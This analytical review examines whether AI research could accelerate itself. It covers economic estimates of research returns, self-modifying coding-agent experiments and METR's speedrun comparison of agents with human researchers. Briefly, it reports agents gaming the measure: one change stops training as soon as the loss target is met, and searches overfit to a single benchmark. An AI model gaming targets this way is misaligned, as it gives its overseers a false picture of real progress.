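Staff totals that include people who do no research are another source of error. Whitfill and Wu (2025) also had to rely on such totals in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If companies have hired salespeople faster than researchers, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than estimated.

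Work on data has the opposite effect. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and that Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Developers' headcounts and stocks of chips don't include the contractors who write and check this data. If Millidge is right that data drives most of the progress, the usual measure of research effort leaves out one of the main inputs. If spending on data has more than tripled each year, r would be lower than the standard calculation suggests.

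### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute

Staff and chips grew together throughout the historical record. In a takeoff driven by software alone, AI labour would grow enormously while the stock of chips stayed the same. The result would depend on how well the added labour could replace chips.

Research labour and compute could be substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, like gas and electric heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like cooks and stoves. Better researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments by choosing and designing them more carefully. But if every promising idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, adding researchers will only increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

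Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula in which σ is constant:

R = [γ · E^s + (1 − γ) · L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

E is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ · L^(1−γ).

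The table gives the conditions under which progress becomes explosive, in terms of λ, β and r. These conditions assume full automation, with AI labour rising in proportion to efficiency while compute for experiments stays fixed. The table also includes an example in which labour grows a thousandfold and γ is 0.5.

| Value of σ | Growth in research effort when labour grows 1,000-fold | Condition for explosive growth |
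|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (example: 0.5) | 2-fold | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | 32-fold | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| Above 1 (example: 2) | 266-fold | r > 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. In the example, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort. Progress could speed up for a while as effort approached the ceiling, but after that it could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

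When σ is 1, only labour's share of the return counts. If compute made up two thirds of research spending, γ would be about two thirds and r would have to exceed 3. This adjustment for fixed compute is far larger than the cut of about a quarter that Davidson and Houlden applied. The usual threshold of r = 1 applies only when σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants to do, then:

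ln(E/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies responded by increasing compute per employee more than proportionally. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number depends on research compute divided by training compute. As frontier models grew, a full-scale experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies still devoted more of their budgets to compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate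 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The disagreement between the two versions isn't due to chance. The second version gave a value near or below zero in all the smaller samples and alternative measures that Whitfill and Wu checked. The standard error understates the uncertainty in the first version. Its σ falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar to the main one, but under their own conditions a σ of 0.89 would rule out explosive growth for any positive β.

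The second version has a serious weakness in its data. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. In the second version's favour, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed σ so drastically if raw compute were the right measure.

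Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, which could loosen the constraint. If doubling efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the chips could run, research effort would double whatever the value of σ, and the condition would again be r > 1. The compute savings don't help if experiments have to keep up with frontier models that also use the better algorithms. The gain then applies equally to training and research, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

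The dispute again depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly make such experiments more informative. However, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates of σ inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly give some research teams more staff or AI labour and others more compute. Ho and Whitfill propose similar experiments. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

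### From steady growth to a sudden jump

Even a perfect measurement of r would describe a period when research inputs grew fairly steadily, whereas full automation could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude almost at once. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this jump from the amount of text that AI systems can produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, per day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and their estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

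If research effort triples every year, it takes more than six years to grow a thousandfold. Over that time, new staff can learn from earlier results, and each generation of models can build on the last. A sudden thousandfold increase leaves no time for this, and some problems have to be solved in sequence no matter how many researchers are available.

The immediate effect of a jump in research effort depends on λ, but the steady historical record provides little evidence about its value. A thousandfold increase in research effort initially makes efficiency grow about 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only about 11 times as fast if λ is 0.35. Both values are compatible with r = 1, provided β equals λ. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations of this type mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

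The ratio g_A / g_R is based on steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues don't expect to continue during a takeoff. The historical ratio is therefore more useful for judging whether a takeoff could begin than for predicting its later course.

Fixing the stock of chips creates another problem because it would stop training runs, as well as experiments, from growing. If many past gains came from methods that work better at larger scale, some of the progress that analysts attribute to research effort came from training compute. Chan and colleagues think this biases r upwards. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates the effect, using slightly different figures from Gundlach's team. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing. At a fixed 10^18 operations per training run, it would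 have doubled about every 13 months. With research effort tripling each year, the slower rate lowers r from about 1.1 to about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they knew training runs were about to get larger. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. Academic groups with few chips do find some such methods, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to search for more. If many remain undiscovered, the slow progress at fixed scale is a poor guide to what automated research could achieve.

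Forethought also raises the possibility that larger training runs make whole groups of new methods worth using. A takeoff would begin with far more compute than researchers had in the past, so they might have a large supply of undiscovered improvements to work through before a lack of new chips slowed them down. There is little direct evidence for either argument, because the leading developers have never had to work for years with a fixed amount of compute. Ho doubts that large gains at fixed scale are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found more of them already. After examining this evidence, he considers a takeoff from software alone less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think the limits on compute rule it out.

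## Agents that rewrite their own code and what their score curves measure

The historical record is hard to interpret because staff, chips and training runs all grew together. Experiments with self-improving agents avoid this problem. Researchers let an AI agent change its own program for hours or days, and they log every change, test and dollar spent. In most of these experiments, the agent changes only its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around its language model (the base model). The base model stays the same, so gains can't come from a larger training run. The log also seems to contain both quantities needed to calculate a return, the effort and the resulting improvement.

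### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove such things about practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It then repeats four steps:

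1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which stores every earlier version that still works. It favours agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent programs this improvement into a copy of its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts ten coding tasks. If it copes with those, it attempts 50 more. On the harder benchmark, the best agents go on to 200 tasks in total.
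4. If the child can still edit code, the system stores it in the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and already has nine working children is about as likely to be chosen for further modification as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. This keeps the search from building only on the current best agent. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

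Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent resolves one by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks, but Claude made the edits to the agent's own code in both cases.

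Each run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, cost about $22,000 and raised the score from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2 percent and the agent that had reached 38.0 percent scored 30.7 percent.

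The changes would be familiar to anyone who builds coding agents. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace one passage instead of overwriting the file, and to try again if an attempt changed only the tests. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. The leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the run roughly caught up with existing human designs.

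### When the agent that makes the edits stays fixed

Improvement compounds only if better agents also make better edits, which a rising score doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an ablation, a run with one part of the system switched off. The archive still grew and the improved agents still attempted the tasks, but the original agent made every edit.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
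|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Agents edit themselves, but the best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Agents edit themselves, but there is no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the fixed editor, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so about 60 percent of the gain did not depend on compounding. The remaining 11 and 10 points might come from agents getting better at improving agents.

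These gaps are fairly weak evidence. The Polyglot gap is only five tasks out of 50. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests its result is stable, but the repeats didn't cover the fixed-editor version.

The full SWE-bench run also cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor run, which cost about $10,000. Part of the extra spending came from better editing, which produced more working agents to test. In the full run, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made the edits. Over 80 iterations, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26, and testing one of them on 60 tasks costs about $350. Improved agents were therefore less likely to produce broken ones, which is a form of compounding, but this doesn't show that their working edits were more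 valuable. With another $12,000, the fixed-editor run might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had tapered off early.

The ablation may also understate what compounding could achieve. Even in the full system, o1 proposes the improvements and a fixed rule picks the parents, and neither gets better during the run. The agents improve only at carrying out o1's proposals, which is a small part of what a researcher does.

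In the fourth row of the table, agents that edited themselves but always built on the top scorer did hardly better than the fixed editor. Self-editing seems to have helped much only when the system also built on lower-scoring agents, so the choice of which agent to build on may matter as much as the editor's skill.

### Predicting which agents will have good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which solves more coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using the family trees of completed runs. For every agent, they compared the score that the search had used to judge it with the best score that any of its descendants reached.

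The correlation between an agent's own score and how well its descendants did was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, so the agent's score explained only about 8 to 15 percent of the variation. The correlation is probably weak partly because of noise. Most agents attempt 60 tasks or fewer, and an agent with many descendants is more likely to have one that scores well by luck. The true link between coding skill and self-improvement could therefore be stronger than measured.

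Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up every test that any member of the clade has taken:

estimated potential = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose one agent passes five of ten tests and its two children pass eight and nine of ten. The agent's own score is 50 percent, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) passes 22 of 30 tests, or 73 percent. Another agent passes seven of ten, but its children pass only five and four, so its clade passes 53 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate the second agent higher, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would rate the first higher.

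The system chooses which agent to edit next by drawing a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its clade's pass rate and picking the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for clades with few tests, so new lines still have a chance of being picked. The system decides separately when to test and when to edit. It tests one agent on one task at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents.

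The clade estimate correlated much better with the later success of descendants, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant to keep the comparison fair. The final agents differed by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. Both systems started at 40.0 percent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time, 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, partly because it edits and tests in parallel.

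A much longer run used 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On related tasks that the search had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its ancestor.

The weak correlation matters for estimating returns because a feedback loop depends on agents becoming better at research. Benchmark scores measure how well agents solve coding tasks, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that these scores can rise without a matching improvement in research ability.

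### Successors in 2026

Each edit in these two systems starts from a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) instead gives the editing agent two attempts to compare. Comparing one agent's attempts at different tasks can reveal a recurring weakness, while comparing two agents' attempts at the same task can reveal what the better one did differently. The base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. With 200 tests and 24 edits, the score on a Polyglot subset rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent on the same budget.

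The run took about 40 hours on eight high-end graphics chips. Without further editing, the resulting agent also improved from 16.7 to 26.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so its gains extended beyond Polyglot exercises. However, Liu and colleagues could run few repeats, and the Polyglot curve can barely rise further because only about four tasks remain unsolved.

Other researchers have focused on cost, most of which comes from testing. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that uses a language model to judge from their code which of two agents is better. One comparison costs about four cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. SIFT ranks each new agent with up to ten comparisons and tests the promising ones first.

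SIFT started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent, again with o3-mini, and reached 35.1 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 edits, for about $150. Three repeats scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 edits to reach 30.7 percent. But SIFT's judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than o3-mini. Without a judge, SIFT scored 29.8 percent, so some of the improvement came from outside the agent.

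Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed benchmark tests from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each generation of their system, ELITE, the agent proposes seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy of itself. It then reads the seven versions and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm that the program runs, but nobody measures how well it solves tasks until the run is over.

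On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent on average over three runs. A run cost about $8. The Darwin and Huxley systems did slightly better, Darwin at 86.7 percent for about $45 and Huxley at 88.3 percent for about $30.

Ren and colleagues later tested the successive agents from one of the ELITE runs. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. Four more accepted changes, two of which made the agent worse, brought it to 86.7 percent. The first change accounted for about four fifths of the total gain.

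The seven separate copies behind that first step help explain why. Six of them scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent on their own, so the starting agent probably had an obvious weakness that almost any sensible edit would fix. When Ren and colleagues started from a more mature agent with Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose more gradually, from 71.7 percent to 73.3 after one accepted change, 80.0 after three and 83.3 after six. Whether self-improvement produces an early jump followed by a plateau therefore depends on how much work people have already put into the starting agent.

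In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present an agent that searches for better programs to solve a given problem and revises its own search method along the way. It can change how it picks candidates to build on, what it remembers and how it instructs its helpers. They gave it 100 attempts at each of 21 problems, including programming contests, code for graphics chips and geometric puzzles. On ten contest problems, its average score was 20.5 percent higher than that of the strongest rival system, which used the same base model and number of attempts.

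Some of the revisions clearly helped. In a puzzle about packing circles into a square, the agent had made no progress for 17 attempts. It then found that its programs couldn't reliably reproduce the best arrangement so far, so it stored that arrangement as data, and its results began improving again. In another case, it discovered that one of its revisions had been keeping the five worst candidates instead of the five best.

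The revisions' overall contribution is harder to determine. On 14 of the 21 problems, at least 70 percent of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without revisions. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled ablations to future work. The agent also starts afresh on each problem, so improvements cannot build up across problems.

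### Calculating a return from one curve

The tested ELITE run is a good candidate for the calculation because its scores belong to known generations. The agent's first accepted change came in generation 2 and its last in generation 9. Eth and Davidson's definition of r, which uses cumulative research effort, then gives:

return = ln(output at generation 9 / output at generation 2) / ln(effort up to generation 9 / effort up to generation 2)

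This takes the number of generations as the input, on the assumption that each costs about the same. It also assumes λ = 1, so that effort can simply be added up over time. With the share of tasks solved as the output, the return is:

ln(86.7 / 81.7) / ln(9 / 2) = 0.06 / 1.50 = 0.04

The share of tasks solved is only one reasonable measure of output, so a return of 0.04 on that measure doesn't necessarily mean that research on agents is almost hopeless. When the share rises from 81.7 to 86.7 percent, the failure rate falls from 18.3 to 13.3 percent, so the agent fails 27 percent less often. An analyst could also measure output by the inverse of the failure rate, or by the odds of success, which are the tasks solved divided by the tasks failed.

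The input is just as uncertain. Counting from generation 1 leaves out the work of the people who designed the starting agent, who drew on years of experience with similar tools. Nobody knows how many generations of automated work that equals. The table shows the return for three measures of output and three guesses about earlier effort.

| Measure of output | No earlier effort | Worth 10 generations | Worth 20 generations |
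|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Inverse of the failure rate | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Odds of success | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.37 |

Estimates of the returns from the same run range from 0.04 to 1.37, on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. All of them leave out the large first jump, and including it would raise the middle figure in the bottom row from 0.82 to 2.3. The gain between generations 2 and 9 is only three tasks out of 60, about the size of the random error in a single score.

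### Why the result is not r

Even a much longer and more precise curve wouldn't solve the problem, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out the consequence formally. Let V be the starting score as a fraction of 1, and let each round of revision add a positive gain. The gains can't add up to more than the room left:

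gain 1 + gain 2 + gain 3 + … ≤ 1 − V

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, so an agent's gains must shrink towards zero however skilled it becomes. An agent that starts at 60 percent can gain ten points at most four times. Its score curve would therefore flatten even if ideas weren't getting any harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency has no such limit nearby and can double repeatedly.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found shrinking gains when Claude models repeatedly revised their solutions to 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. For the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the average gain fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9 over successive rounds. They point out that solved tasks contribute nothing to later rounds and that the unsolved ones are harder. Either effect could lower the average even if the model revised just as well as before.

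Converting scores into training compute, the unit in which r measures progress, is not a sensible way around the cap in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The conversion requires estimating how much more compute a base model would need to reach the improved score with the old scaffold. With that scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0 percent and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.0 percent. With the improved scaffold, they scored 50.0 and 59.5 percent. The old scaffold was holding both models back, so a better model alone did not raise the score, and the calculation would attribute an absurdly large reduction in compute to the new scaffold.

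The score curves also differ from r because the base model is fixed. An agent that edits only its scaffold can't complete the loop in which better methods produce better models and better models improve research. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that every frozen model has a maximum score that no scaffold can exceed. If so, a curve may level off because the agent is nearing its model's limit, even though plenty of ideas for better models remain. Agents that improve training code are closer to the real loop in this respect.

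The runs are also very short. Cumulative effort doubled little more than twice between generations 2 and 9 of the ELITE run, while the historical record for language models covers roughly fourteen doublings of efficiency. Most of the runs start with a deliberately simple agent, so early progress is easier than at the frontier, where people have already found the standard tricks.

Selection biases the curves upwards. A search tries many agents and reports the one with the highest score, which is probably inflated by luck. Suppose 40 agents could each solve 40 percent of tasks in the long run, and each attempted 60 tasks. The best of them would score about 54 percent by chance, so the curve would rise by about 14 points without any improvement in the agents.

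Fu and colleagues ran SIFT on TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The highest-scoring agent in the search solved 19 of 50 tasks, up from 14 for the starting agent. In three repeats on the full set of 89 tasks, it averaged 28.1 percent, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2 percent. The highest-scoring agent's main new feature was switched off by default. The agent that the judge preferred solved 18 of 50 tasks in the search but averaged 36.7 percent on the full benchmark.

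Repeated testing can also steer a search towards changes that help on only one benchmark. Ren and colleagues took agents that had evolved on SWE-bench Pro and tested them on two other benchmarks. The table shows the change in score from the starting agent, in percentage points, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
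| Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |

ELITE never used test scores during its run, and it is the only one of the three whose gains carried over substantially. When Ren and colleagues changed it to pick the best of the seven copies by testing them, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7 percent, but its scores on both other benchmarks fell.

The contrast is sometimes smaller. With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the base model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 15.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 6.0 and 8.0 on the others. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2 percent. Part of the improvement in these runs is therefore real, but the share varies too much for a standard correction to turn a search score into a measure of general progress.

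## Agents that run machine-learning experiments and the returns to spending more on them

Some agents improve the code that trains a model instead of their own scaffold. This work is closer to AI research. The agent changes the code, runs the training, and keeps the change if the model learns faster or better. Researchers can often measure progress as a speedup in training time or steps, which is close to algorithmic efficiency and isn't capped at 100 percent. They can also record what the agent spends on tokens and chips to see how much progress each additional dollar buys.

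### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model began as a version of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants must bring its loss on unseen web text down to 3.28 using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything else, including the model's design, the low-level code and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text. Because everyone uses the same chips, a shorter time means a more efficient method. (Some of the gain comes from making the chips work faster, which saves time but no calculation.)

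When the contest began in May 2024, training took about 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, it took under 90 seconds. Some of the ideas have also worked at a far larger scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives the example of Muon, an optimiser that cut the training time by 21 percent in October 2024. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it.

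The contest lets us compare agents' progress with people's because an agent can start from any past record and try to improve on it, as people did. A public log lists how much time each record saved. Since early 2025 the gains have been small and fairly regular, with none above 8 percent. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the total speed-up, so an analyst can learn a lot about the work involved by asking a few people. But the log lists only ideas that worked, and the best ideas for training a tiny model may not be the best for a frontier model, as METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, points out.

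### What a one percent speed-up costs people

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to compare what progress costs with agents and with people. It first had to estimate the human cost. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8 percent speed-up, had taken about 142 hours, or about 14 hours per percent. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked.

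METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code and the discussion around it. These estimates came to about 10 hours per percent, but for the six records covered by the interviews they were more than a third too low. After correcting for this, METR settled on about 16 hours per percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The true time per record could be much higher. One of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours an average record took directly.

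The cost of a one percent gain hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Under the research production law with λ = 1, the effort needed for a given percentage gain rises in proportion to A^β, so a constant cost while speed doubled means that β is close to zero, which would make r extremely large. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range, and its data are too rough to rule out a much lower r. If the cost had risen by half during that doubling, β would be 0.58 and r about 1.7, and estimates this rough could easily miss such a rise. The estimate also leaves out the effort behind the outside research from which contestants borrow ideas.

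### The expenditure horizon

METR then compared this cost with what agents achieve for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget x at which the agent and a person would make equal progress:

agent's speed-up in percent after spending x = x / $2,500

The agent gives better value than people at smaller budgets but worse value at larger ones. This reversal happens only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. An agent that gave at least as good value as people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, and if that were true across all of AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

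METR gave six models up to about $10,000 and five days each. The models started from a training-time record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and each could use 32 H100 chips at once to test ideas. Training times vary from run to run, so METR retested each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so both models had horizons of zero.

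The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speed-up of about 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, with a speed-up of about 1.5 percent. That amount pays for 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. METR values all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 at about $250,000, so the best agent matched only a small part of it.

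Some of the speed-up would also be of little use elsewhere. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents and judged about 70 percent of the ideas good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each training step. A typical rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss reached 3.28, a trick that helps only with this target. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of a few numbers.

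The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as the following table shows.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people need only $1,000 for each percent, they overtake the agents almost immediately. If they need $10,000, the same agents look several times more valuable than in METR's main estimate. The ranking of the two models also changes at the lowest cost. METR reports only one run for each model, so the difference between them could be luck.

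About 70 to 90 percent of the agents' spending went to experiments rather than to running the agents themselves, partly because METR gave them constant access to so many chips. A thriftier setup would reach the same speed-up for less money. But the curves had largely flattened by the time they crossed the human line, so making the agents cheaper would move the crossing point only slightly.

The models may also have seen the public speedrun records in training. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying known speedrun improvements. METR therefore started from the March 2026 record and checked that no model had knowledge of later ones. But that record already included some improvements made by agents, which probably left fewer easy gains. The AI companies haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. The test also covers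 only agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone.

### Why an agent can stall early

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple explanation for why an agent can beat people at first and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent can reach only those below a certain height but picks them more cheaply. They assume that the number of apples is fixed, that pickers find them at random, and that finding one doesn't help anyone find another.

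Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, which has another meaning here.) Spending on people is x_H and spending on agents is x_A, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Then:

apples remaining = h · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

Spending on either people or agents reduces the number of low apples (the term before the plus sign), but only spending on people reduces the number of high apples (the term after it). An agent working alone can therefore never bring the remaining share below 1 − h, however large its budget.

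Suppose an agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that people would pick 63 percent of all apples for $100,000. The table shows the share picked at different budgets.

| Total spending | Agent alone | People alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% | 37% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 63% | 67% |
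| $300,000 | 30% | 95% | 96% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is about $34,000, meaning that it matches what people achieve with that budget. Running it again for another $34,000 would add only about one percentage point, because it has already found nearly all the improvements it can. People would add about 20 points with the same money, so the agent is not a substitute for them at any larger budget.

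The best mix starts with the agent and switches to people once the next dollar buys as much from them. That happens when spending on the agent reaches:

x_A = (1 / k_A) · ln[ h · (k_A − k_H) / ((1 − h) · k_H) ]

The formula applies if h · k_A is greater than k_H, since otherwise the agent isn't worth using. METR points out that the expenditure horizon can be much larger than the money an agent saves. In the example, the switch comes at about $13,500, when the agent has picked 22 percent of the apples. Hiring people to pick those would have cost about $25,000, so the saving is less than $12,000, or about a third of the horizon.

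Earlier improvements made by people don't change an agent's performance relative to people, because people find easy and hard improvements alike. Earlier agents find only the easy ones, which leaves fewer for the next agent. METR's starting record included improvements made by agents, which could therefore have shortened the measured horizons.

Cunningham and Shetty connect the model to the research production law by defining algorithmic efficiency as:

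A = [ln(1 / apples remaining)]^(1/β)

If only people work, A equals (k_H · x_H)^(1/β), so one percent more cumulative spending always raises efficiency by 1/β percent, and 1/β equals r when λ = 1. If only the agent in the example works, the logarithm can never exceed ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, and the return to further spending falls towards zero. An analyst who fitted r to the agent's curve would therefore get a lower estimate the longer the run lasted, even though the return to human research hadn't changed.

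The agent can still contribute to a feedback loop if the improvements it finds help to build a successor with a longer reach. Cunningham and Shetty assume that the agent's reach grows in proportion to the number of apples picked, once there are enough to build a useful agent. Without human work, progress then sustains itself if:

(apples per unit of height near the agent's reach) × (height gained per apple) > 1

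Each new model would make the improvements that had just become feasible and then stall until its successor arrived. Whether these jumps grew or shrank would depend on how many improvements were only slightly too hard for the current model. Nobody has measured this for AI research.

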